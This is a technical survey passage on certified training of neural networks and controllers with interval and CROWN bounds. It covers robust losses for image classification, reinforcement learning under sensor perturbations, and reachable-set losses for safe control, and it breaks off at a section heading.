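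*Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2018) applies abstract interpretation, a program analysis technique, to neural network training. Abstract interpretation runs a program on sets of values instead of single values. The paper's system, DiffAI, runs a neural network on sets in a way that allows training on the result, and it offers several set types that trade precision for speed. The first provable training methods had handled networks with at most two convolutional layers. A later version of DiffAI, described in *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks* (2019), could train standard deep classifiers such as ResNet-34 and DenseNet-100.

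### The robust loss

A classifier gives each class a score and picks the class with the highest one. Bound propagation turns each score into an interval. Gowal and colleagues build a set of worst-case scores, $\hat z(\epsilon)$, from the lower end of the correct class's interval and the upper ends of all the others. Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss $\ell$, rises when the correct score falls or any other score rises. The loss on the worst-case scores is therefore at least as high as the loss on any image within the radius. Training minimizes a mixture of the ordinary loss and this robust loss:

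$$L = \kappa\, \ell(z, y) + (1-\kappa)\, \ell(\hat z(\epsilon), y),$$

where $z$ holds the scores for the unmodified image and $y$ is its label.

Suppose the correct label is "eight", and a network gives "eight" a score of 3.5 and "two" a score of 2, with bounds of $[2, 5]$ and $[1, 3]$ on those scores. In the worst case the scores are 2 and 3, so the bounds do not rule out a mistake. The ordinary loss is 0.20 and the robust loss is 1.31, so their weighted sum with $\kappa = 1/2$ is 0.76. Apart from an overall factor, this weighted sum is the objective from the start of this report with $\lambda = (1-\kappa)/\kappa$.

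The dependency problem matters even here. If the last layer computes the two scores as $3h$ and $2h$ from one neuron $h \in [1, 2]$, separate intervals give a worst-case margin of $3 - 4 = -1$. The true margin is $h$, which is at least 1. Gowal and colleagues avoid this error by merging the last layer with the comparison between classes and bounding the difference directly. This gave a small but consistent improvement.

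### Raising the radius gradually

At the start of training, interval bounds on a deep network are so loose that the robust loss is a poor guide. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reports that training on interval bounds alone frequently diverges. Gowal and colleagues started with $\epsilon = 0$, where the worst-case scores equal the ordinary ones, and slowly raised it to a target. They also lowered $\kappa$ from 1 to 1/2. When they removed parts of the method one at a time, they found that the gradual increase in $\epsilon$ was necessary.

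The target radius can exceed the radius used in the final check. For MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, their best result at $\epsilon = 0.1$ came from a network trained at 0.2. The practice continues in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026), which uses networks with a bound on how fast their outputs can change. Some of these networks were trained at a fixed radius of 0.4, rather than on a schedule, for a certificate at 0.3.

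### Cheap bounds for training, tight bounds for checking

IBP made certified training much faster. On a small MNIST network, one pass through the data took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with IBP and two minutes with an earlier method based on linear bounds. Training with IBP also changed the network so that the intervals became tight. Gowal and colleagues measured verified error, the share of test images without a proof that the classifier gets them right. At $\epsilon = 0.3$ on MNIST, intervals alone gave 8.21%, and an exact solver given up to ten minutes per image reduced this only to 8.05%. The solver helped more on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, where it lowered verified error from 55.88% to 49.98% at $\epsilon = 2/255$.

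CROWN bounds are usually tighter than IBP bounds, but they can be looser on a particular network. Zhang and colleagues' 2019 paper reports a verified error of 10.68% under IBP and 65.26% under CROWN for the same IBP-trained MNIST network. One reason is that IBP's lower bound on a ReLU's output is never negative, whereas CROWN's sloped lower bound can be. A safe final check therefore includes the bound used in training, or uses a complete verifier, which returns the exact answer given enough time.

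The same paper introduced CROWN-IBP, which runs intervals forward to find each neuron's range and then makes one backward CROWN pass from the output. The program computes a lower bound on the margin by each method and trains on a weighted average:

$$(1-\beta)\, \underline m_{\text{IBP}} + \beta\, \underline m_{\text{CROWN-IBP}}, \qquad 0 \le \beta \le 1.$$

CROWN-IBP averages a CROWN lower bound with an interval lower bound, and the average is sound because both bounds are. The CROWN bound helps most early in training, when intervals are loosest. The interval bound keeps the method effective at large radii, where training on linear bounds alone had produced worse networks. On CIFAR-10, CROWN-IBP lowered the verified error from 55.88% to 46.03% at $\epsilon = 2/255$. At $8/255$ its verified error was 66.94%, so about a third of the test images were guaranteed to be classified correctly.

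Those numbers are no longer the record, but research on certified training still uses small images. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) uses CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, with images 32 and 64 pixels wide, and calculates certified accuracy with complete verification. How much a verifier can prove also still depends on the training method. In *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025), a verifier had a precision score of 0.96 on a CIFAR-10 network trained with DiffAI and 0.01 on a network trained against a standard attack.

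### What carries over to control

The schedules transfer with little change. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained controllers for simulated robots to tolerate sensor errors. With one algorithm, they raised the radius steadily over the first three quarters of training. With another, they warmed up for one million steps without any robust term, then raised the radius over 500,000 steps and kept it at its full value for 500,000 more. In a closed loop, one can also schedule the number of time steps, which Shen and Chou increase during training.

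It also makes sense to use different bounds for training and checking. A final check can split the initial set or unroll more steps, which would take a lot of computation at every weight update. But plain intervals, the fastest bound to compute from image classification, are often too crude for a closed loop, where they can give a gradient with the wrong sign, as in the earlier example with $x + u$.

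### What changes in a closed loop

For a classifier, the researcher chooses the size of the input set. In a control loop, the researcher chooses only the size of the first input set, because each step's output set becomes the next step's input set. Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri (2023) give a small example in *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation*. The state starts at 1, the sensor can be off by 0.5, the controller outputs the sensor reading, and the next state is the state plus the command. If we ignore random noise, the first command lies in $[0.5, 1.5]$ and the next state in $[1.5, 2.5]$. The next sensor reading can then be anywhere in $[1, 3]$, a range twice as wide as that of the first reading.

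The program also composes the same network with itself many times. A three-layer controller that runs for 50 steps behaves like a 150-layer network that repeats the same three layers, with a copy of the dynamics after each repetition. If each step's bound is 10% too wide and the excess compounds, the final bound is about 117 times too wide. Training cannot adjust one step separately, because all steps share the same weights. A weight change that tightens the bound at step 1 may loosen it at step 40, and the gradient adds up the effects from all steps.

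The dynamics add nonlinear operations, such as products and sines. These matter more than extra layers in a classifier would, because training cannot change them. IBP worked for images because training could adjust every layer until its intervals became tight, but in a control loop it can adjust only the controller. In reinforcement learning, equations for the dynamics may not even be available, and a verifier can't pass a set through a simulator that only accepts single states.

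Unlike image classification, control problems have no labels. Nobody knows the correct steering command for every state, for example, and several commands may work equally well. The loss must instead use a reward, a goal or an unsafe set. The training data also shifts, because the controller's actions determine which states it visits.

Finally, a classifier can be verified on only some of its inputs. With a verified error of 67%, about a third of the images still have a guarantee. A safety proof for a controller has to cover every step, because a single unproved step can leave the whole run without a guarantee.

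### SA-PPO: bounding the change in a command

The 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues was one of the first to bring these bounds into reinforcement learning. Its setting is narrower than full reachability. The system is in state $s$, but the controller sees a reading $\hat s$ that may differ from $s$ by up to $\epsilon$ in each coordinate. Their method SA-PPO modifies proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm whose controller outputs an average command $\mu(s)$ and adds random noise with covariance $\Sigma$ to explore. SA-PPO adds the penalty

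$$\mathcal R(\theta) = \frac12 \sum_s \max_{\|\hat s - s\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \big(\mu(\hat s) - \mu(s)\big)^{\!\top} \Sigma^{-1} \big(\mu(\hat s) - \mu(s)\big).$$

For each visited state, this quantity measures the most a sensor error can shift the average command, relative to the exploration noise. The program replaces that maximum with an upper bound, which it computes much as CROWN-IBP does.

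In effect, the command for the true state serves as the missing label. But the penalty doesn't measure whether that command is good, so a controller that outputs the same command everywhere gets a perfect score. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the tension between consistent commands and good ones with a three-state task in which a sensor error can make any state look like any other. The best ordinary policy earns 100 with accurate readings and 0 under the worst errors. A policy that acts at random regardless of its readings earns 50 in both cases.

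They justify the penalty with a theorem. The reward that a policy can lose to sensor errors is at most

$$2\left(1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right) R_{\max}\, D,$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward in one step and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which reduces the weight of later rewards. $D$ is the largest difference that an error can cause between two distributions over commands, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). With their $\gamma$ of 0.99, the factor in front of $D$ is about $19{,}800\,R_{\max}$. But total discounted reward always lies between $-100\,R_{\max}$ and $100\,R_{\max}$, so no policy can lose more than $200\,R_{\max}$ anyway. The theorem is informative only if $D$ is below about 0.01 at every state, and training computes the penalty only at states the controller visited. It gives a reason to use the penalty, but in practice it's unlikely to certify a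 reward.

SA-PPO worked well as a training method. On a simulated humanoid robot with 376 state variables, the strongest of five attacks cut ordinary PPO's reward from 5,271 to 884, while SA-PPO's fell from 6,401 to 4,690. A variant that searched for the worst reading instead of bounding its effect did better, falling from 6,624 to 6,074. The reason to use the bound is therefore its guarantee about each command, since it did not give the higher reward under attack.

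### RADIAL: bounding the loss or the overlap between actions

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses the same mixture of ordinary and robust loss as Gowal and colleagues, with IBP for the bounds. Its framework, RADIAL, has two forms of robust loss.

For continuous commands, RADIAL bounds the PPO loss itself. PPO makes a command more likely if it led to a better result than expected, and less likely if it led to a worse one. RADIAL computes the range of probabilities the controller could assign to each recorded command under sensor errors. It uses the lowest probability for good commands and the highest for bad ones, which gives an upper bound on the loss for the recorded steps.

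For games with a few discrete actions, RADIAL penalizes overlapping bounds. The network estimates a value $Q(s, a)$ for each action and takes the action with the highest value. If $a$ is the action taken, $y$ is an alternative and $\Delta = \max(0, Q(s,a) - Q(s,y))$ is the gap between them, the penalty is

$$\Delta \cdot \max\!\big(0,\; \overline Q(s,y) - \underline Q(s,a) + \tfrac12 \Delta\big).$$

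Suppose "up" has a value of 5 and "down" a value of 3, and sensor errors can move each estimate by 1.5. The upper bound for "down" is 4.5 and the lower bound for "up" is 3.5, so the penalty is $2 \times (1 + 1) = 4$. If errors can move the estimates by only 0.5, the penalty is zero. Multiplying by $\Delta$ lets the bounds overlap for actions of nearly equal value, since confusing those actions does little harm.

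On the Atari game BankHeist, an attack that changed each pixel by at most 1/255 cut an ordinary agent's score from 1,326 to 30. RADIAL's agent scored 1,350 with and without the attack. Oikarinen and colleagues avoid the term "certified defense", which they consider misleading because the training provides no certificate for unseen data. The robustness may also be specific to the perturbations used in training. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023) reports that ordinary agents coped better with changes in brightness, contrast and rotation than agents trained with RADIAL or with SA-DDQN, a relative of SA-PPO for discrete actions.

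### From one decision to a whole trajectory

A controller can score well on a one-step penalty and still drift far off course. Take the unstable system $x_{t+1} = 2x_t + u_t$, starting at zero, with the command $u_t = -k\hat x_t$ and a sensor error of up to $\epsilon$. The error shifts each command by at most $k\epsilon$, so the SA-PPO penalty is proportional to $k^2$. The state, however, can deviate from zero by

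$$d_{t+1} = |2-k|\, d_t + k\epsilon, \qquad d_0 = 0.$$

| Gain $k$ | Largest shift in one command | Largest deviation after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $0.5\epsilon$ | $56.7\epsilon$ |
| 1.5 | $1.5\epsilon$ | $3.0\epsilon$ |

The penalty is nine times lower for the gain of 0.5, although that controller lets small errors grow by 50% at every step. The task reward would probably push the gain back up, but the penalty favors lowering it, which is the wrong direction. The penalty doesn't depend on the dynamics, so it can't distinguish a shift that the system will correct from one that it will amplify.

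RADIAL's loss bound is similarly limited to the states in the recorded data and the estimates of how good each command was there. If a sensor error changes a command, the system may move to a state that is not in the data and has no bound.

With discrete actions, certifying every decision certifies the whole episode, because none of the agent's actions can change. Zhang and colleagues achieved this on Pong, but only for the starting conditions they tested. If $n$ decisions lack a certificate and each allows $m$ actions, a full check has to try up to $m^n$ action sequences (the paper prints $n^m$, apparently by mistake). Twenty such decisions with two options each give more than a million sequences.

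Oikarinen and colleagues therefore use a shortcut that follows a single trajectory and always takes the action with the lowest estimated value among those the bounds allow. By this measure, an earlier robust agent scored zero on the game RoadRunner, even though 60% of its actions had certificates. The shortcut is not a bound either, because the action that looks worst now may not lead to the worst episode. In a small test on another game, it overestimated the true worst case in 3 of 40 episodes at two of the five radii.

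Bounding the whole trajectory requires passing the set of possible commands through the dynamics and feeding the resulting states back into the controller. Yang and colleagues do this with a learned model of the environment, and train on the lower bound this gives for the reward over an entire episode.

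## How does a control task become a loss on sets?

Bounding a whole trajectory produces a sequence of boxes, one for each time step. Gradient descent needs a single number to minimize, so the designer must translate "reach the goal", "stay there" and "avoid the obstacle" into arithmetic on the boxes' edges. If this arithmetic measures the wrong thing, the gradient can be useless even when the boxes are sound and tight.

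### Measuring a box

Let $\underline x_t$ and $\overline x_t$ be the lower and upper corners of the box at step $t$, and let $g$ be the goal point. Chaudhury and colleagues measure progress by the distance from the box's center to the goal, summed over all steps:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{goal}} = \sum_t \left\| \tfrac12(\underline x_t + \overline x_t) - g \right\|_2 .$$

Because every step counts toward the loss, arriving early lowers it. The width of the box has no effect. If the goal is at 7 on a line, the boxes $[6.9, 7.1]$ and $[0, 14]$ both score zero.

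Overlap measures how much of the box lies in a region with corners $a$ and $b$:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{overlap}} = \sum_t \prod_i \max\!\big(0,\; \min(\overline x_{t,i}, b_i) - \max(\underline x_{t,i}, a_i)\big).$$

Training should raise the overlap with a goal and lower the overlap with an obstacle. If the box misses an obstacle, so does every trajectory of the model, but partial overlap with the goal doesn't prove that the system reaches it, because the reachable states may all be in the part of the box outside the goal. To prove that the system reaches the goal, the verifier needs a box that lies entirely inside it. An overlap term can make this harder, because once a box is inside the goal, its overlap equals its volume, and the optimizer can raise the overlap by making the box larger. In one experiment by Chaudhury and colleagues, the loss subtracted 15 times the overlap and added 4 times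 the volume, so each extra unit of volume inside the goal lowered the loss by 11.

The loss can penalize the box's volume or the sum of its widths, and the two have quite different gradients. A box with sides 2 and 0.1 has a volume of 0.2. Trimming 0.05 from the short side halves the volume, while trimming 0.05 from the long side reduces it by 2.5%. A volume penalty therefore mostly thins sides that are already thin. A sum of widths treats all sides equally, though it adds meters to radians unless the designer rescales them. Shen and Chou penalize width when they train dynamics models as well as controllers. They also add a reachable-set penalty to a planner's score for each candidate plan.

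*Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) takes a third approach, for robot policies that act on camera images. Its loss combines imitation with a penalty on the width of the set of possible commands, measured along its widest coordinate and divided by the size of the intended command. The penalty applies only to the excess above a threshold, so the optimizer stops narrowing a set that is already narrow enough. The program treats the divisor as a constant when it differentiates, because otherwise the network could lower the penalty by issuing larger commands.

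The last measurement is the change from one box to the next, starting at some step $t_{\text{inv}}$:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{inv}} = \sum_{t \ge t_{\text{inv}}} \|\overline x_{t+1} - \overline x_t\|_2 + \|\underline x_{t+1} - \underline x_t\|_2 .$$

This term encourages an invariant set, which is a set that the system never leaves once it has entered. The term is stricter than necessary because it penalizes a box for shrinking as much as for growing, while the proof only requires the next box to fit inside the current one.

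### A dead gradient inside an obstacle

Suppose an obstacle occupies $[2, 3]$ on a line and the box for some step is $[2.2, 2.6]$. The overlap has length 0.4. Moving the box slightly left or right doesn't change the overlap, so its derivative with respect to position is zero and the gradient doesn't indicate which way to move the box to avoid the obstacle. The derivative with respect to width is not zero, so gradient descent shrinks the box without moving it. If the box shrank to the single point 2.4, the overlap would be zero, even though the vehicle would then be certain to hit the obstacle.

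Wu and colleagues, who train on a curriculum of growing horizons, use a product instead:

$$\max(\overline x - 2,\, 0)\cdot\max(3 - \underline x,\, 0) = 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.48.$$

The two factors are the distances the box would have to move left or right to clear the obstacle. Moving it right by $s$ changes the product to $(0.6 + s)(0.8 - s)$, which has a slope of 0.2 at $s = 0$. Gradient descent therefore moves the box left, toward the obstacle's nearer edge. Shrinking the box to the point 2.4 would lower the product only to 0.24, so the optimizer can't remove the penalty that way.

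The product also has a drawback, because its slope is small when the box is deep inside the obstacle. The slope with respect to the box's position is twice the distance between the centers of the obstacle and the box, so it is zero when they coincide. In the example, it grows from 0.2 to 1.4 by the time the box leaves on the left. The slope with respect to width (moving each edge outward by the same amount) is already 1.4 at the start, seven times the slope with respect to position. The first few updates may therefore narrow the box more than they move it.

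### Distances from a black-box verifier

Wang and colleagues defined two measurements on reachable sets in 2021. Their geometric distance to the unsafe set is the square of the gap between the two sets if they are apart, and minus the size of the intersection if they intersect. For the goal the signs are reversed, and training maximizes a weighted sum of the two distances. When the reachable set is entirely inside an obstacle, moving it slightly doesn't change the size of the intersection, so the gradient gives no direction out. The squared gap also flattens near contact, with a slope of only 0.2 at a gap of 0.1.

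The other measurement is the Wasserstein distance, the lowest cost of moving one distribution of mass onto another. The program spreads mass evenly over the last reachable set and over the goal or unsafe region, and compares the two. For intervals, if the cost of moving is the square of the distance, the total is

$$(\text{difference in centers})^2 + \tfrac{1}{12}(\text{difference in widths})^2 .$$

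For the box and obstacle above, this gives $0.01 + 0.03 = 0.04$. It increases as the box moves left, so a loss that pushes the two apart has a usable gradient. However, the measurement covers only the last time step, so a collision halfway through the run doesn't change it. Only a separate yes-or-no check accounts for safety at earlier steps.

On the oscillator benchmark, the verifier proved that the controller reaches the goal from the whole initial set with the Wasserstein distance, but from only 60% of it with the geometric distance. Wang and colleagues found this 60% by repeatedly splitting the initial set and keeping the pieces that passed. They attribute the shortfall to the over-approximation and to the use of intersection, which gives a positive score even to a reachable set that only partly covers the goal.

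Training took 55 updates with the Wasserstein distance and 65 with the geometric one, compared with about 13,700 for a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. This comparison overstates the advantage, since each update with either distance requires several reachable-set computations. However, the reinforcement learning algorithm also produced a worse controller, which avoided the unsafe set in all 500 simulated runs but reached the goal in only 79.2% of them.

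The estimated gradients are the weak point, because Wang and colleagues change all the weights at once by random amounts. This requires few verifier runs, but it credits each weight with the combined effect of all the changes. Changing one weight at a time would separate the effects, but it would take 2,340 reachable-set computations per update for a controller with 1,170 weights, such as the one Chaudhury and colleagues later trained for a simple vehicle. Rober (2025) argues in *Practical Techniques for Reachability-Based Safety Verification of Real-World Neural Feedback Loops* that the method is too restrictive because it leaves no room for other learning objectives.

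### A penalty on cells that leave the safe set

*Failing with Grace*, also from 2021, combines a set-based penalty with imitation. A rectangular robot has to move through two rooms and a corridor without touching the walls. The network first learns from 500 safe trajectories, and a second training phase adds the penalty.

The program divides the space of positions and headings into cells. For each cell it bounds the command with IBP, adds the command's range to the cell, and measures how much of the resulting box $C$ lies outside the known safe cells $S$:

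$$V = \operatorname{vol}(C)^{1/3} - \operatorname{vol}(C \cap S)^{1/3}.$$

The penalty is the sum of $V^2$ over all cells. The cube root keeps thin boxes significant in the sum. For example, a box of 1 by 1 by 0.001 has a volume of 0.001, but the cube root is 0.1. The gradient can still be dead if a box lands entirely outside the safe cells, because moving it slightly leaves the second term at zero, and the optimizer can only shrink it.

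The method covers only one time step, but starts from everywhere in the safe space. If every cell ended up inside the safe set after one step, the set would be invariant and a longer horizon would be unnecessary. The program refines only the cells whose boxes leave the safe set. This kept the finest partitions to between 5,500 and 7,000 cells, compared with at least 14,000 for a uniform grid.

In the experiment, the weight on the penalty rose from zero to its final value over 50 rounds:

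| Network | Cells after refinement | Reduction in unsafe volume | Increase in original loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three hidden layers, fine cells | 6,990 | 84.6% | 7.2% |
| Three hidden layers, coarse cells | 1,180 | 54.4% | 5.6% |
| Two hidden layers, fine cells | 5,536 | 30.9% | 7.4% |

Finer cells seem to help, but the final penalty weights also differed between the runs, so the table doesn't isolate the cause. None of the three networks reached zero. The method bounded how much of the space might be unsafe and mapped where, which is the "grace" in the title.

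### Training on CROWN boxes without a reward

In 2025, Chaudhury and colleagues dropped both the demonstrations and the black box, so their controllers learn entirely from measurements of CROWN boxes. Most of their experiments use a unicycle model, which has a position and a heading and takes a forward speed and a turning rate as commands. The obstacle course has obstacles centered at (2, 4) and (8, 2), and its network has three hidden layers of 16, 32 and 16 neurons. The quadrotor model has six state variables, three for position and three for velocity, and includes some drag and coupling between the axes. Its network has hidden layers of 24, 48 and 24 neurons.

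| | Unicycle, obstacle course | Unicycle, invariant set | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time steps | 24 | 40 | 20 |
| Training epochs | 20,000 | 16,400 | 3,000 |
| Weight on goal distance | 8 | 8 | 50 |
| Weight on goal overlap, as printed | 20 | 15 | −50 |
| Weight on obstacle terms, as printed | −15 (overlap) | 20 (overlap) | 500 (entry), 100 (proximity) |
| Weight on volume | 0.5 | none listed | 40 |
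| Weight on change between boxes | none | 100 | none |

The printed signs of the loss weights can't all be right. Training minimizes the loss, and the printed overlap formula gives the volume inside a region, so the goal weight should be negative and the obstacle weight positive. On the obstacle course both signs are reversed, which would reward collisions. In the invariant-set experiment only the goal weight has the wrong sign. The text describes the overlap term as a penalty on volume outside the region, which would explain both signs on the obstacle course, but not the positive obstacle weight in the invariant-set experiment or the negative goal weight for the quadrotor. Since the trained vehicle did avoid the obstacles, a misprint seems more likely than a mistake in training. Anyone reproducing the work should take the signs from the code.

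The sizes of the weights also matter, because the overlap term penalizes collisions only weakly when boxes are tight. The unicycle's initial box is 0.2 wide in each position coordinate. If a box of that size lay completely inside an obstacle, it would add at most $15 \times 0.2^2 = 0.6$ to the loss at that step. Moving the box's center 0.075 farther from the goal adds the same amount. As the volume term gradually shrinks the boxes, it reduces the collision penalty further.

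For the quadrotor, Chaudhury and colleagues replaced obstacle overlap with two terms based on distance. The program finds the point of the box nearest to the center of a spherical obstacle. If $d$ is the distance from that point to the center and $\rho$ is the obstacle's radius, the terms add

$$\max(\rho - d,\, 0)^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max(\rho + m - d,\, 0)^2$$

at each step, with a margin $m = 1$. The entry term (on the left) applies once the box touches the obstacle. The proximity term applies earlier, while the box is still outside and has a clear direction of escape. That matters because both terms go dead once the box contains the obstacle's center. In the one-dimensional example, the box $[2.2, 2.6]$ contains the center 2.5, so $d = 0$, and slightly moving or shrinking the box changes neither term.

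Rober warns that arbitrarily inflating a constraint can produce an overly conservative controller, and the margin in the quadrotor task is a small example. The goal is at (3, 3, 3), and one obstacle, of radius 0.3, is centered at (3, 4, 3). The goal is 1.0 from that center, inside the 1.3 that the proximity term covers, so a quadrotor hovering exactly at the goal would still incur a penalty of $100 \times 0.3^2 = 9$ at every step. The trained controller moved toward the goal with all its boxes clear of both obstacles, but the loss partly favored stopping short.

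### Evidence from the CROWN experiments

In Chaudhury and colleagues' runs on the Van der Pol oscillator, replacing estimated gradients with CROWN gradients cut the training time from 188 seconds to 45. Wang and colleagues' original paper implies a much longer time for estimated gradients, about 79 minutes (55 updates at 86 seconds each). Most of the difference between 79 minutes and 188 seconds must come from a verifier that needs less computation, a faster computer or a different stopping point, so CROWN gradients explain only part of the total improvement.

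The difference between the methods was clearer on the unicycle course. Estimated gradients worked in Chaudhury and colleagues' reproductions of the oscillator and cruise-control tasks but did poorly here with both affine and network controllers. The estimated-gradient runs used a slightly different loss, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled. Still, one would expect random perturbations to give poor gradient estimates for a network with over a thousand weights.

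The best evidence that the size term has an effect separate from that of the task terms is the earlier comparison of volume weights, where little changed except the bounds. Chaudhury and colleagues infer that the loosely bounded controller would need a verifier that uses far more computation to get similar bounds. This is plausible, but they show the difference in bounds in plots and do not measure the extra computation.

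The invariance experiment started from a box with $x$ between 0 and 1 and $y$ between 9 and 10, and aimed for a goal at (12, 0). After training, the box for step 23 fit inside the box for step 22, so a vehicle in the step-22 box can never leave it. This follows because the program computed the boxes one step at a time, deriving the step-23 box from every state in the step-22 box. If it had unrolled the loop from the initial set, the step-23 box would cover only trajectories that began there, and the containment would not prove this.

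The invariant set runs from 8.417 to 13.911 in $x$ and from −0.553 to 0.458 in $y$. That is about 5.5 units by 1, while the goal region is 1 by 1, so the vehicle could end up 3.6 units from the goal's center without contradicting the proof. The result shows that a fast, loose verifier can find an invariant set if training prepares the controller for that verifier, but it doesn't show that the vehicle settles at the goal.

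The boxes don't need to be sound if they are used only for training. Rober points out that a sound verifier has to check the finished controller anyway, and proposes training on approximate sets guided by simulation. In an early test, approximate sets took 0.33 seconds to compute and sound ones took 31.80 seconds, and the two looked similar. But with approximate sets, a loss of zero would no longer prove anything by itself, and the optimizer might exploit places where the sets are too small.

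### A loss from exact sets

Chung and Kousik (2025), in *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis*, go the opposite way and remove the over-approximation. They use hybrid zonotopes, the exact representation mentioned earlier, which also work if the input set or the unsafe region is not convex (for example, an L-shaped room). Instead of measuring overlap, they ask how far the input set would have to shrink or grow for its image to just touch the unsafe region. If $r^*$ is that scaling factor, the loss is

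$$\ell = 1 - r^* .$$

A network multiplies its input by $k$, its inputs lie in $[-1, 1]$, and outputs of 1 or more are unsafe. At $k = 2$ the outputs cover $[-2, 2]$. Halving the input set would make them just touch the unsafe region, so $r^* = 0.5$ and the loss is 0.5. At $k = 0.8$ the network is safe, and the input set could grow by a factor of 1.25 before the outputs touched the unsafe region, so the loss is −0.25. Here $\ell = 1 - 1/k$, which has a positive slope for every positive $k$. The exact loss can still saturate at 1 in other cases, when even the center of the input set maps to an unsafe output and shrinking the set cannot make it safe.

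Finding $r^*$ means solving a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem in which some variables can take only two values, here representing whether each ReLU is on or off. The solution may not change when the weights change slightly, so its gradient can be zero or undefined. Chung and Kousik therefore let the on/off variables take intermediate values, add a smoothing term and differentiate the conditions for an optimum. Apart from the smoothing, this relaxation can lower $r$ but not raise it, so it can only increase the loss. The method thus also trains on an upper bound. Only the check, run every five updates, is exact, and training could stop well before the relaxed loss became negative.

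With 10 neurons, moving the image out of an unsafe square took 0.08 seconds. With 240 neurons, it took 48 seconds for only five updates. Computing the gradient, which involves inverting large matrices, took 97.9% of that time. The exact check took only 0.3 seconds, even though its worst-case running time is exponential. An earlier method from the same group took 1,598 seconds with 20 neurons and timed out with 30. Each timing comes from a single run, so the individual numbers are rough, but the trend is clear.

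Chung and Kousik also turn invariance into avoidance, by fixing a safe region in advance and declaring everything outside it unsafe. A controller then keeps the system in the region if its next states avoid the unsafe set. For a double integrator with a non-convex region, a network with three hidden neurons passed this check after 625 updates and 12.6 seconds. Chaudhury and colleagues let training determine the invariant set, which gives the optimizer more freedom. Fixing the region gives the designer control over its shape, but a suitable controller may not exist, and the method can't detect that. Training was also sensitive to which of the set's generators the designer chose to scale. Scaling all nine instead of five made the set empty whenever it shrank, which spoiled the gradient.

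In their other demonstration, one network modeled the whole trajectory of a drifting parallel-parking maneuver as a function of time and the maneuver's parameters, and another chose those parameters from the starting position. Training took 80 updates and 13.7 seconds. Because time is an input to the model, the amount of computation doesn't grow with the number of time steps. However, the set computation is exact only for the model, and Chung and Kousik estimated the model's error from samples.

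### Working backward from the goal

The losses so far propagate a set forward and measure where it ends up. Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, compute the sets before training and never differentiate them. They start with one safe path to the goal, found by a standard planner, then work backward from the goal and calculate a zonotope for each step. From every state in one zonotope, some allowed command leads into the next zonotope under any allowed disturbance. These sets are under-approximations, because including a state without a suitable command would break the guarantee.

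The controller then has to learn those commands. Training samples states from the zonotope for step $k$, applies the controller and computes a normalized distance $d$ from the resulting state to the center of the next zonotope, which the program first shrinks to leave room for the disturbance. If $d \le 1$, the next state is certain to land in the original zonotope. For each sample the loss adds

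$$d + 0.1\, e^{\max(d - 1,\, 0)} .$$

The loss has a gradient both inside and outside the set, so it can still guide a state that misses the set. But the boundary hardly affects the loss, because the slope is 1 inside and 1.1 just outside, and it doesn't reach 2 until $d$ is about 3.3. In practice, the controller learns to steer the state toward the center, which keeps it inside the set.

This approach guarantees that a safe command exists at every state in the zonotopes, which none of the forward losses do. It doesn't guarantee that the network outputs a safe command, because training checks only 70 sampled states per step. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and consider forward verification impractical over the many steps of a tracking task. They instead use a statistical guarantee at 99.9% confidence, based on 1,000 simulated runs for each of three starting points.

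All of those runs reached the goal safely, with disturbances up to three times as large as the task specified. The controller also succeeded in 1,000 runs from each of three initial zonotopes, enlarged by 10%, 20% and 30%. From one point outside the original zonotope, an earlier controller that solves an optimization problem at each step found no valid command, while the network drove the car to the goal. The network can therefore work in places where the backward sets provide no guarantee. Each new path requires new sets and new training, which took seven to nine minutes per path for this car model with three state variables.

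## How can bounds stay useful over many time steps?

Bounds on a closed loop usually get looser with every step, so a loss that works well for training a controller over 10 steps may be useless over 50. In 2021, *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* listed this build-up of error as an open problem. For future work, it suggested bounding several steps at once and changing training to make the finished controller easier to analyze. Verified safe reinforcement learning (VSRL), which Wu and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, does both.

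### What goes wrong over a long horizon

The naive interval in the earlier example widened by 50% at every step. At that rate, a box is about 640 million times as wide as the initial set after 50 steps, and it covers every obstacle long before then.

The gradient is then almost no help in steering around the obstacle, because nearly all of it concerns the width of the box. For the product penalty from the previous section, with an obstacle at $[2, 3]$ and a box that has grown to $[-1000, 1000]$, moving the box sideways changes the penalty at a rate of 5, while moving both edges outward changes it at a rate of 2,001. If the bound overflows to infinity, there is no usable gradient.

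Memory is a separate problem, because bounding step $k$ directly from the initial set requires a graph with $k$ copies of the loop. Wu and colleagues report that these graphs become too large for a typical GPU's memory as $k$ increases.

Simple training can sometimes work over long horizons. Chaudhury and colleagues trained over 20 to 40 steps from random weights, without any schedule. This may have worked partly because they drew the unicycle controller's initial weights from a range a tenth as wide as a common default. The controller's first commands were then probably close to zero, which would have kept the unicycle roughly in place and the first boxes small. Small initial weights don't make the start as easy for a quadrotor, because it can tip over. When their own method misses the specification, Chaudhury and colleagues recommend bounding several steps at a time and training separate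 controllers for different starting regions, two techniques used in VSRL.

### VSRL's curriculum

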